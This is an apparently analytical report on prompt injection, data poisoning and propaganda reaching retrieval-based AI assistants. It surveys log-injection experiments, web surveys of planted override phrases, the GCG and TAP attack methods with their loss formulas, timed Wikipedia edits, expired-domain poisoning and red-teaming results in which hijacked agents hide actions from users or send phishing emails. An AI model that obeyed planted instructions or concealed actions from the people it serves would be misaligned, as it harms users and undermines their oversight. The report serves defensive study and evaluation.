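The tests didn't include a reranker or a keyword score. In earlier studies, these blocked many of the cruder attacks until the attackers tuned for them. However, some requests involve no competition for retrieval. Chang and colleagues call it idealised to test an agent by having it read the latest email, but "Summarise this morning's emails" is an ordinary request for an assistant connected to an inbox, and it brings in every message that arrived, including the attacker's.

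### A log that attackers write to

Some live sources routinely include text written by outsiders. A web server's log, for example, records each request it receives, along with a label that the visitor's software uses to identify itself. An attacker can put any text in that label. Security teams increasingly use language models to summarise such logs, which contain more attacker-written text than usual during an attempted break-in.

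Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel*, a self-published report on a small experiment, tested whether text in a log could take control of five open-weight models of up to nine billion parameters. The evaluators hid an instruction in the visitor label of a log entry and asked the models for a summary of suspicious events. The attack succeeded if the summary told staff to contact the attacker's email address about the incident. Across nine conditions of 250 runs each, it succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1%).

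| Planted text | 10 log entries | 50 log entries | 100 log entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry | 60.4% | 0% (always retrieved) | 0% (never retrieved) |
| Repeated entries | 13.6% | 14.0% | 1.2% |
| One entry disguised as a security event | 55.6% | 0% (never retrieved) | 0% (always retrieved) |

The overall average combines very different results. In two conditions the retriever never selected the planted entry, so those zeros don't show whether the models would have resisted it. Without them the rate is about 21%. In two others the entry reached the model every time but had no effect, perhaps because the ordinary entries around it diluted the instruction. In the small batches, planting several copies of the entry worked much less well than planting one. Emerging Evaluations Project suggests that the models treated the repeated text as noise.

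Small batches are common, for instance when an analyst narrows a search to a few suspicious events or when a small firm records few events overnight. A firm that feeds its assistant the replies from one ship would also be working with a small batch.

The set-up was also unusually easy to attack. Only blank lines separated the operator's instructions from the log entries, and the prompt didn't warn that the entries might include commands. The models were small, and old by 2026. A program graded the summaries by preset rules, which may not always distinguish a summary that followed the planted text from one that quoted it as evidence. The experiment is better evidence that batch size and retrieval matter than that one attempt in six would succeed against a real security team.

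### Injections on the public web

In all these experiments, the researchers planted the attacks themselves. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked for attacks that other people had planted. They searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injections, such as variants of a command to ignore earlier instructions. They found 27,860 matches. Many came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers sorted the matches, some of them in groups, and kept those that were written as instructions to a machine.

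The researchers confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or websites. That is roughly one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. Site operators had placed about 81% of the injections themselves, so it was the exception for an outsider to insert commands into someone else's page. Another 18% were in material that third parties had posted, such as job advertisements, and only 220, or 2%, were in comments and other user contributions.

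To study the purposes of the injections, Khodayari and colleagues added 3,312 more from targeted searches of two other databases. Some of the 15,387 injections had more than one purpose, so the categories overlap.

| Apparent aim | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupt automated readers, mostly by making them output nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 |
| Expose visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 |
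| Override the task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Extract secrets | 13 |

Most of these authors appear to have wanted AI crawlers to leave their pages alone. Data theft, the purpose of the hijack at the shipping firm, accounts for fewer than one in a thousand cases. Many authors copied each other's wording, and 54 templates cover 95% of cases.

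About 87% of the injections were invisible to a person viewing the page. Half were in HTTP headers, the technical details a server sends with a page, which a parser that keeps only the page's text would normally discard. But such a parser can make the remaining injections more dangerous, because converting the page to plain text removes the code that shows an instruction was hidden. Khodayari and colleagues gave 13 models pages containing 100 of the injections, in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injection in 3.9% of runs with plain text and 1.1% of runs with the page's full code. Part of the difference arose because a fifth of the runs with full code ended in an error, mainly because the page was too long for the model.

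Google searched several editions of the same archive and also found mostly pranks, search-engine promotion and attempts to deter AI agents. It found few attempts to steal data or delete files, and judged them unsophisticated. The number of malicious injections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google did not publish the starting number, so the increase could be a few pages or thousands.

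Neither search can show how much harm these injections have done. Both counted texts on pages without observing whether any agent read them or what it did next, and the models in the summarising test had no tools to act with. Both searches matched known phrases, so they would miss instructions in unfamiliar wording, and Khodayari and colleagues would also have missed most of those in other languages. A site can also hide its injection from ordinary crawlers by showing it only to visitors that look like AI agents. Chang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a flaw catalogued in 2025 that let a planted email extract sensitive data from a commercial assistant without any action by the user. A survey of the web would miss a similar attack on the shipping firm's inbox because it cannot read private email.

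## Why is live information easier to falsify than a settled archive?

Recent events are easier to falsify because few independent reports exist, retrieval systems favour new pages, corrections arrive after someone has used the answer, and stored copies preserve an error after the source has removed it. For example, when the port authority posts a notice at 09:10 that berth 4 is closed, almost nobody else has written about the closure yet. A forged notice that the berth has reopened would contradict only that page and perhaps an email from the terminal company, whereas a false claim about the year the port built the berth would contradict decades of harbour records and newspaper reports, whose readers have had time to correct earlier mistakes.

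### Few reports, and a preference for the newest

In the first hours of an event, a forgery may have to outrank only one genuine passage, or none. Researchers call a topic with little reliable coverage a data void. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) suggests that in a void, a chatbot connected to a search engine falls back on whatever the search returns, including unreliable sites. Some voids last for years because no journalist covers the subject, but nearly every breaking story starts as a data void.

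More reports don't make a claim more reliable if they all repeat the same mistake. In June 2025 a false story spread that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran. The airline Cargolux said its tracking data showed that none of its flights had entered Iranian airspace. According to NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, *The Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au still carried the claim, and chatbots repeated it as fact. A system that checked the claim by counting reputable outlets would have found good support for it.

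A dispatcher wants the latest notice, so the firm has a sound reason to rank new pages higher. One simple method halves a passage's score after every fixed period h:

score = similarity × 0.5^(age / h)

Suppose h is six hours. At 15:10 the genuine closure notice is six hours old, which halves its score from 0.86 to 0.43. A forged notice posted a moment ago has a similarity of only 0.60, but its score hasn't decayed, so it ranks first. The attacker can repost the forgery whenever its score falls, while the port authority has no reason to repeat a notice that is still valid. The firm can't drop the age factor, because a genuine reopening notice has to outrank the older closure notice.

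### Corrections that come too late

Wikipedia offers a rough measure of how quickly people correct false text. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) examined 18 months of its edit history. Of the English edits that someone later reversed, about half lasted less than five minutes, but roughly a third lasted more than an hour and a tenth more than a day. The shipping firm's software reads its sources every ten minutes, so if an edit lasted an hour, the software would collect it about six times. Many volunteers watch Wikipedia for vandalism, while a small trade-news site may have nobody doing so.

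False news can do damage within minutes if software acts on it. On 23 April 2013, attackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted at 1:07 p.m. New York time that explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell about 140 points, or 1%, within roughly three minutes, and the companies in the S&P 500 briefly lost about 136 billion dollars in market value. The Associated Press and the White House denied the report, and prices had recovered by about 1:13.

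Many observers blamed trading programs that scan headlines and place orders automatically. Human traders and programs that react only to falling prices probably sold too, so the share of selling due to headline-reading software is uncertain. The correction restored the index within minutes, but too late for anyone who had already sold at the bottom. No language model was involved, but the shipping firm's assistant has the same timing problem. If it diverts a ship at 09:25, the ship loses time even if a dispatcher learns the truth at 09:40.

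### Expired addresses and timed edits

Carlini and colleagues studied training data, not live retrieval. Their two attacks exploit the delay between when one person checks a source and when another copies it.

The first attack works because large image collections often consist of a list of web addresses with captions. Users have to download the images themselves, sometimes years after the list was made. By then some of the domain names have expired, and anyone can buy them and serve different images from the same addresses. The researchers could have bought control of about 40,000 images, or 0.01% of a collection of 408 million, for $60.

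Researchers bought a few expired domains from each of ten image collections, served no images and logged the requests. In six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. In a separate simulation, they replaced 1,000 of the images and trained an image model on the result. The model mislabelled a chosen picture as the attacker intended in 60% of cases. They also searched two collections for signs that anyone had already used the attack and found none.

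The second attack needs control of a page for only a short time. Wikipedia publishes a full copy of its English edition twice a month, and many developers train on these copies. The copying software works through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace, which makes the time t at which it will reach a given article predictable:

t ≈ t₀ + (t_prev − t₀,prev)

Here t₀ is when the current run started, and the other two terms are when the article was copied in the previous run and when that run started. Most predictions of the copying time were within about 30 minutes of the researchers' best estimate of the actual time. An attacker can make a false edit shortly before the software copies the article, and the published copy will keep the edit even if an editor reverses it minutes later.

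Without making any edits themselves, Carlini and colleagues calculated that at least 6.5% of such edits would get into the copy. This is the source of the figure that Zou and colleagues cite for Wikipedia. The estimate leaves out account bans and edit limits, which would reduce it in practice. Estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

Both weaknesses carry over to live retrieval. The shipping firm's source list contains web addresses that someone judged trustworthy in the past. If a terminal company changes its name and lets its old domain lapse, whoever buys that domain can publish pages that the assistant will treat as trusted. An attacker who knows that the firm's software fetches pages at 09:20 could change a page at 09:19 and restore it at 09:21. Anyone who checked the page later would see nothing wrong, but the firm's index would still hold the false version.

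The percentages for training data do not apply to retrieval. Planted items have to shift the model's parameters during training, so their number and share of the data matter, whereas a single retrieved passage may be enough if it reaches the context window. Timing is also less of a problem for an attacker, because a false edit doesn't have to coincide with a twice-monthly copy if the software rechecks the source every ten minutes.

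The defences that suit an archive are hard to apply to news. Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for every item so that a downloader can reject anything that has changed. A page of port notices is supposed to change, so this check would also reject genuine updates. Carlini and colleagues also suggest holding back copies of Wikipedia for a day, by which time editors would have reversed about 90% of the vandalism. With the same delay, a notice about dredging at berth 4 would arrive after the work had finished.

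Frequent fetching at least gives the firm a chance to collect the correction, but the retriever can still select the error if the software keeps the old page alongside the corrected one. Deleting the forged page also won't remove any note about it from the assistant's long-term memory.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known case of false news aimed at chatbots is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. It published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, although one of its main English sites had only about 955 visitors a month. *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?*, a post by the nonprofit American Sunlight Project, describes the suspected purpose as "LLM grooming", which means mass-producing false stories to change what language models write.

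In March 2025 NewsGuard published an audit of ten leading chatbots, which the AI Incident Database's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) reproduces in full. One of its questions was why Ukraine's president had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. He had not, but six of the ten chatbots said he had. Across all questions, the chatbots repeated false claims in 33.55% of answers, refuted them in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%.

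Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test that April and found little support for the grooming theory.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each worded in three ways | 13 questions, each put to every chatbot eight times |
| Wording | Neutral, assuming the claim is true, or meant to produce misinformation | Yes-or-no questions |
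| What counts as a failure | Repeating the claim, even with a caution | Confirming the claim |
| Failures | 33.55% of 450 answers | 5% of 416 answers |
| Answers with links to the network | 56 (12%) | 34 (8%) |

The two tests differ far more on false answers than on links to the network, which suggests the choice of chatbots, the prompt wording and the scoring explain much of the gap. A third of NewsGuard's prompts imitated a user who wants misinformation, and some included instructions for getting around the chatbot's safeguards. Alyukov and colleagues also object that NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts.

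Time may also have played a part. Five of the 13 questions came from NewsGuard's report, which had refuted those claims online a few weeks earlier. UTS (2025) describes an informal retest of two of them that November, including the one about Truth Social. ChatGPT and Copilot called both claims false and linked to fact-checkers.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to Pravda sites to data voids. Their three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine, produced no links to the network. All 34 links came from narrow questions about details that the mainstream press had hardly covered. This fits their explanation, but the sample is small, and 28 of the 34 links came from Copilot, so the result may partly reflect how Copilot searches.

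The two explanations are compatible, since a propagandist can look for a void and fill it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that they can't rule this out, but they point out that the Pravda network republishes almost everything and doesn't concentrate on neglected topics. Part of the dispute is about what "grooming" means, because Alyukov and colleagues define it mainly as getting falsehoods into training data, while NewsGuard was also concerned with pages that chatbots retrieve. Leaked plans from another Russian operation provide some evidence of intent. Lautman, in *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, relays Bloomberg's reporting that the plans included reference websites that AI developers would collect as data, and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems. The plans don't show whether any of this worked.

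Measurements from 2026 still vary widely, largely because the questions differ. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test with NewsGuard that put 30 questions about recent Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods to six chatbots. The chatbots refuted the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time, and left them unchallenged less often than the first page of ordinary search results did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both the chatbots and the ordinary results.

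GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports much worse results, because its questions deliberately targeted data voids. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large both repeated a contested or false claim in about 70% of 128 answers. That figure includes answers that attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry and warned that nobody had confirmed it. Claude presented the claim as true in 28% of the answers that repeated it (about 20% of all 128 answers), and Mistral did so in 48% (about 34% of all 128). When asked eight times whether Russia had captured a certain village, Mistral sometimes said yes without qualification and sometimes said there was no evidence.

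A third measurement, from a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, doesn't fit the data-void account well. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election from four AI search assistants. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states appeared in 34.6% of the Russian-language answers, 9.8% of the English ones and 4.0% of the Latvian ones. They appeared most often on well-documented topics, where a data void can't be the reason. But the answers were generally factual, so the study is better evidence about which sources assistants cite than about how they come to repeat falsehoods. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of the hostile citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions.

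In another audit, *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem*, Lin and Blachez (2026) report that chatbots' results also differed by language, with pro-China falsehoods repeated 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. They attribute the gap partly to the sources available in each language. An assistant that reads port news in several languages may therefore be easier to mislead in some of them.

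Together, these results suggest that the Pravda network is a minor source of false answers and that missing or poor coverage is a larger one. The distinction matters less for the shipping firm than for a study of Russian strategy, because without good coverage of berth 4, a false notice gets through whether someone planned it or a clerk typed the wrong number.

### What changes without a search provider

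All four effects of time apply equally to closed models, because they arise in the sources and the retrieval software. Most of the chatbots in these audits run on closed models. Connecting a model to live search can increase the number of false answers. Mezha, a Ukrainian news site, reported that chatbots repeated 35% of the false claims in NewsGuard's tests, up from 18% a year earlier. NewsGuard attributed the rise to chatbots using search results to answer some questions they had previously declined.

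Commercial search companies try to push spam down their rankings, and they can fix a bad answer for every user at once. After NPR showed Microsoft the questions that Bing's summaries had got wrong, Bing stopped showing summaries for those questions. An operator that collects its own pages and ranks them by similarity and age has neither advantage unless it builds something comparable. It also has to notice for itself when a trusted domain changes hands.

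A list of banned sites is hard to maintain because the Pravda network keeps adding domains. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also found that Wikipedia pages cited the network. According to The Decoder, Copilot stopped quoting the network's sites in March 2025 but then cited its posts on VK, a Russian social network. GDI tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the list and for one with it. The number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly changed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other, though the sample was too small to detect a modest effect.

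Commercial filtering is uneven too. In NPR's test, Google's summaries refuted most of the falsehoods, while Bing's failed to refute most of them. None of these studies ran the same model with and without a search provider's filtering, so they can't show how much protection it gives. An operator can get the same filtering for web pages by connecting an open-weight model to a commercial search service, but that wouldn't filter the shipping firm's inbox or the port authority's feed, which the firm reads directly. But a firm that reads only a few known sources gives strangers fewer places to plant false information than a chatbot that searches the whole web.

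## Does publishing the weights make these attacks easier?

Published weights help an attacker design a planted text, but the large differences in hijacking rates between current models seem to come mainly from how their developers trained them. A competitor who wants the shipping firm's cargo lists can download the same model the firm runs. If the firm used a closed model, the competitor could still query it through a paid account, but couldn't look inside it, and the developer could monitor the account. How much this difference matters depends on whether an attacker needs to look inside the model.

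### What gradients add

With the parameters, an attacker can calculate which changes to a planted text make the model more likely to obey it. The attacker first picks a target output, such as a sentence in which the assistant agrees to send the cargo lists, and then searches for the planted text that minimises this quantity, called the loss:

loss = −log p(target | context + planted text)

Here p is the probability that the model writes the target, and the context is everything else in the model's input.

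The probability of the whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Suppose the target has three tokens, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. Their product is 0.09, and the loss is 2.41. If changing one word of the planted text raises the first probability to 0.6, the product triples to 0.27 and the loss falls to 1.31.

Finding that word by trial and error would take a long time. Beam has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, so a planted text of 20 tokens has roughly three million possible one-token changes. Only an attacker with the parameters can calculate the gradient, which estimates how much each of these changes would raise or lower the loss, all at once. The estimates are rough because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny adjustment, and replacing a token is a large one. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist changes.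 It then runs the model on each candidate, keeps the best one and starts again.

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, adapted GCG to agents that call tools. Their version leaves the attacker's instruction unchanged and adjusts the tokens before and after it, which produces a plain instruction between two strings of gibberish. They got better results when they optimized for a sentence agreeing to the task than for the tool call itself, which has to follow an exact format. They also had to discard candidates that split into different tokens when placed in an email or a calendar entry.

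The competitor doesn't know what a dispatcher will ask on the day the email arrives. An attacker can allow for this by minimising the average loss over k invented situations:

average loss = (1/k) × Σ −log p(targetᵢ | contextᵢ + planted text)

The Σ means adding up the k losses, one for each situation. Hofer and colleagues found that texts designed for many tasks worked at least as well as texts designed for one, and also worked on tasks not included in the search. Keeping the dispatchers' questions private would therefore give the firm little protection.

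### Private rehearsal and a fixed target

An attacker with the weights can also test attacks before sending them. The competitor can run the firm's model on its own hardware with an imitation inbox and port feed, try thousands of emails, and send the firm only the best one, which may be enough to hijack the assistant. If one email in 200 would work, an attacker who had to test them on the firm itself would need to send about 138 for an even chance of success, and somebody would probably notice.

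An attacker can rehearse the same way on a closed model, but every trial passes through the developer's servers, costs money and leaves a record. The developer may still not recognise the trials as an attack, because a customer testing its own product against prompt injection would send much the same text.

A rehearsal is less useful if the imitation differs from the firm's system, though, and the weights are just one part of that system. The competitor would also have to guess the standing instructions, the names of the tools and the passages that the retriever selects along with the email. Hofer and colleagues gave their attackers full knowledge of the agent's design, following Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Their success rates therefore apply to an unusually well-informed attacker.

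The firm's copy of the model also stays the same until the firm replaces it, so an email that worked in the attacker's tests should keep working until then. The same email may work against many companies that run that version.

Defenders can also use gradients to find weak points before attackers do, and they can examine the model's internal activity for signs of trouble. But Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues argue in *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) that openness can currently favour attackers, because defenders have no cheap and reliable way to repair what they find. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code and check the result, but a model has no such line to correct. Light retraining often doesn't remove a weakness for good, and a robust repair would probably require training the model again at great expense.

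This review of earlier research contains no new measurements, and Zingg and colleagues expect that better tools could change the balance. The repair problem also affects closed models, but their developers can at least add a filter for all customers at once.

### Attacks that don't need the weights

Keeping a model's weights secret would be a strong defence if attacks that don't use them were weak. Hofer and colleagues tested whether they are by running GCG, which uses the weights, and a black-box method on the same open-weight models. The black-box method, Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), uses one language model to write candidate injections and another to score, from 1 to 10, how far the target agent complied with each. TAP then develops the promising candidates and drops the others.

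The study tested both methods in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated workplaces. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says CAISI also based some of its hijacking tests on AgentDojo. The study used 80 pairs of tasks, each combining an ordinary user request with a harmful action the attacker wants. An attack counted as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action in the simulation, for example by sending an email.

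On Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of attempts and GCG in 24.1%. TAP produced fluent orders that claimed authority, while GCG's search was unstable and often failed to settle on an effective text with a reasonable amount of compute. However, TAP used GPT-5 to write its injections and did worse with less capable models. Some models with strong safety training refused to write injections. The result therefore depends partly on how capable a model the attacker can use to write them, and GCG might have done better with more compute.

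The comparison suggests that, at this budget, querying the model freely helps an attacker more than calculating gradients does. It doesn't show that weights are useless, because someone who downloads an open-weight model can use TAP as well as calculate gradients, without being monitored.

The results for GPT-5, a closed model, provide some evidence that keeping weights secret helps protect a model. Texts that GCG had tuned on the small open-weight models didn't work on GPT-5, so having those models' parameters didn't help an attacker who lacked GPT-5's. TAP succeeded in about 5% of attempts, but it had to send candidate texts to GPT-5 and read the replies. Hofer and colleagues conclude that the need for this access remains a meaningful barrier. Secret weights don't explain GPT-5's resistance to TAP, however, because TAP doesn't use any target's parameters.

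### Attacks that carry over to other models

An attacker can also design an injection on one model and use it on another, which researchers call transfer. Open weights might help someone attack a closed model this way, but most of the evidence so far suggests that injections transfer well from robust models to weaker ones and poorly in the other direction.

*It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) measured what share of the tasks hijacked on one web-browsing model were also hijacked on another. Injections that worked on GPT-5 transferred to other models 82.5% of the time on average, and to the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 88.8% of the time. Injections that worked on DeepSeek-R1 transferred 39.1% of the time on average. A likely explanation is that injections that work on a weak model can be too crude to work on a stronger one, while those that get past strong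 training usually get past weak training too.

This pattern makes secrecy less useful for everyone else. The competitor could use an ordinary paid account to develop its email on a robust closed model, and the email would have a fair chance of also working on the shipping firm's open-weight model. The competitor wouldn't need to know which model the firm uses.

### The Gray Swan competition

The largest body of evidence comes from a public contest run by Gray Swan, an AI security company, with support from AI developers and the British and American government testing institutes. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 of those attempts succeeded.

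Each participant wrote text for one place an outsider might control, such as an email, a product review or a comment in a code file. To succeed, the text had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide it from the user. In one of the 41 scenarios, a user asks for a list of urgent emails. The planted text tells the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the list, so the user misses the deadline.

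Dziemian and colleagues describe the open-weight models as generally less robust, but attacks succeeded most often against a closed model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 8.5% of attempts. The lowest rate, 0.5%, was also for a closed model, Claude Opus 4.5. The four open-weight models were Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 VL and Meta's SecAlign 70B. Attacks on Kimi K2 succeeded 4.8% of the time, above the overall average of 3.2%, and at least one attack succeeded against DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario it faced.

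Gemini's rate was 16.2% in scenarios where the agent operates a computer by looking at screenshots, and 8.9% in those where it calls tools. Kimi K2, DeepSeek V3.1 and SecAlign 70B can't process images, so they weren't tested in the screenshot scenarios. Without those scenarios, Gemini would still have the highest rate, but by a much smaller margin.

It is also hard to estimate everyday risk from these success rates. Participants could see the whole conversation up to the planted text and knew which action they had to trigger. Few real attackers would have that information. But a low success rate per attempt doesn't stop someone who keeps trying, and participants eventually broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios.

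After the contest, the researchers collected 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on every model in the contest and two that hadn't taken part. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Weights | Attacks that worked in the rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |
| Nova 1 Premier (Amazon) | Closed | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
| Kimi K2, without written reasoning | Open | 35% |
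| Kimi K2, with written reasoning | Open | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |

These figures are much higher than the contest rates because every attack in the collection had already worked at least once. They also overstate the gap between strong and weak models, because each model's test included the attacks that had already succeeded against it, and the collection has 276 of these for Qwen3 VL but only 44 for Opus 4.5.

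The 44 attacks that first broke Opus worked on 44% to 81% of tries against each of the other models. None of the attacks that first broke Qwen3 VL worked on Opus, and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, although 25% to 64% worked on the more vulnerable models. CAISI, which contributed to the analysis, interprets the data the same way in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The Opus sample is small, and participants who reused a successful text on several models may have inflated the transfer rates.

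Some of the most widely effective attacks were simple. One participant wrote 63 nearly identical texts that presented the agent's work as a simulation with its own control panel. The texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, and finding this attack did not require gradients.

However, the contest can't show how much published weights help attackers, because participants had no practical way to use them. Gray Swan hid the models' names and shuffled the labels for each participant, so someone attacking Qwen3 VL couldn't reliably tell which model's weights to download and practice on. Everyone had the same black-box access to every model, so the differences in the results reflect how well each model resists attackers with only that access.

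### CAISI's hijacking tests

In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In a simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details.

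CAISI compared Chinese models with American ones, though many people could read this as a comparison of open with closed models. The four American models were GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Opus 4 and gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI had published. The announcement also gives the ratio without the underlying rates. Twelve times as likely could mean 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%, which would call for very different precautions. The announcement quotes the US commerce secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", so the agency was not publishing in a politically neutral setting.

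By July 2026, the best Chinese open-weight models were resisting attacks better. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 31 public attacks, none hijacked the model into performing any of four harmful tasks. Public attacks are the easiest to prepare for, since developers can read them and train their models to resist them.

CAISI also used an automated system that writes an attack, tests it on the model and searches for a stronger one. This is closer to what the shipping firm's competitor would do in a private rehearsal. The system needed more rounds to succeed against GLM-5.2 than against the other open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6, but fewer than against the closed American models. CAISI ran it five times per model, but with only one harmful task and one place to plant the attack, so the ranking could change with a broader test. The system also worked against closed models, which suggests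 that it doesn't depend on gradients.

CAISI also tested the open and closed models under different conditions. It left the developers' system-level safeguards on for the closed models, as customers would use them, and ran the open-weight models without any added safeguards. The comparison is fair for a firm choosing between a finished service and a bare model, but it can't show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves, because a filter may have stopped some attacks before the closed models acted on them.

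### Reflection's tests of Beam

The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Reflection AI's own model, Beam, with ten other open-weight models. Reflection used two tests, MirrorDojo and MirrorDyn, which are versions of the public AgentDojo and AgentDyn tests that run on Mirror, Reflection's software for running agents. Each attacked run contained one fixed message, written as if it came from the user, that asked the agent to complete the attacker's task first.

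Reflection then repeated the tests with a short policy in the agent's instructions to treat retrieved text as data, ignore any instructions in it and carry on with the user's task. The table shows the share of attacked runs in which the agent completed the attacker's task, out of 949 runs per setting on MirrorDojo and 560 on MirrorDyn.

| Model | MirrorDojo, no policy | MirrorDojo, with policy | MirrorDyn, no policy | MirrorDyn, with policy |
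|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.9% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 1.2% | 0.3% | 4.6% | 2.3% |
| Muse Glimmer | 3.0% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 0.5% |
| Beam | 3.1% | 0.3% | 3.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 17.9% | 0.5% | 10.0% | 0.7% |
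| gpt-oss-120B | 32.5% | 5.2% | 38.6% | 11.6% |
| Inkling 1T | 43.4% | 1.1% | 45.4% | 4.6% |

Beam resisted the attack well, but five of the other models did better on both tests. Reflection ran the tests itself and had an interest in the outcome, so it is somewhat reassuring that the ranking it published doesn't place its own model near the top. Nemotron 3 Ultra looks safer than it is, because it completed only about a fifth of its ordinary tasks on MirrorDyn even without an attack, and an agent that fails at most tasks is also less able to carry out an attacker's instructions.

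The policy cut Beam's hijacking rate to 0.3% on MirrorDojo, from about 29 hijacked runs to three, and to 0.0% on MirrorDyn, from about 20 to none. It had almost no effect on Beam's ordinary work. When there was no attack, the share of tasks Beam completed fell by 1.0 percentage point on MirrorDojo and rose by 1.7 points, the equivalent of one task, on MirrorDyn.

If the runs were independent, zero successes in 949 runs would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 560 with a rate of up to about 0.5%. The runs reuse the same tasks, so the actual upper limits are higher.

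A more serious limitation is that the attacker never adapts. Every model received the same message, with and without the policy. Reflection has published both the policy's text and Beam's weights, so a real attacker could test the message on Beam with the policy in place and keep rewriting it until it worked. The developer does not claim that the results cover such an attacker.

Gray Swan's outside test of Beam used an adaptive attacker. Its automated system, Shade, tried up to 200 attacks per scenario, with scenarios taken from 85 recorded sessions of coding and personal agents. Individual attempts rarely worked, but Reflection reports that a persistent search could succeed in most scenarios. For example, if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, there would be an 87% chance that at least one of 200 attempts succeeded.

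Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so its attacks may work better against some models than others, and Reflection advises caution in comparing models on this test. Beam is also part of a public bug bounty in which participants attack complete agent products. The results should better show how well an agent resists attacks with its surrounding safeguards in place.

### Separating openness from the other causes

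Every model in Reflection's table of test results has published weights, yet success rates on MirrorDojo ranged from 0.0% to 43.4%. Differences in training are the most likely reason. In the Gray Swan contest, a model's score on a difficult science exam was a poor predictor of its resistance to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85%, but attacks on Gemini succeeded nearly twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model family and its training affect resistance more than general ability does.

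Some developers now train models specifically to resist injected instructions, and they can do this whether or not they publish the weights. This training does not stop every attack. Meta built SecAlign 70B for this purpose, but 217 of the successful attacks in Gray Swan's collection were against it.

A model's age also matters, partly because newer models tend to have had more of this training. Attacks succeeded against DeepSeek V4 Flash in 17.9% of runs on MirrorDojo and against its successor, V4.1 Flash, in none. Among closed models, the rerun rate fell from 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 16% for Gemini 3 Pro. Age doesn't explain everything, since Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, still had a rate of 17.0% on MirrorDyn. But open-weight models have tended to trail the best closed ones by some months, as GLM-5.2 did in CAISI's assessment. A test of the models available on a given day may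 therefore compare open-weight models with an older generation of training to closed models with a newer one.

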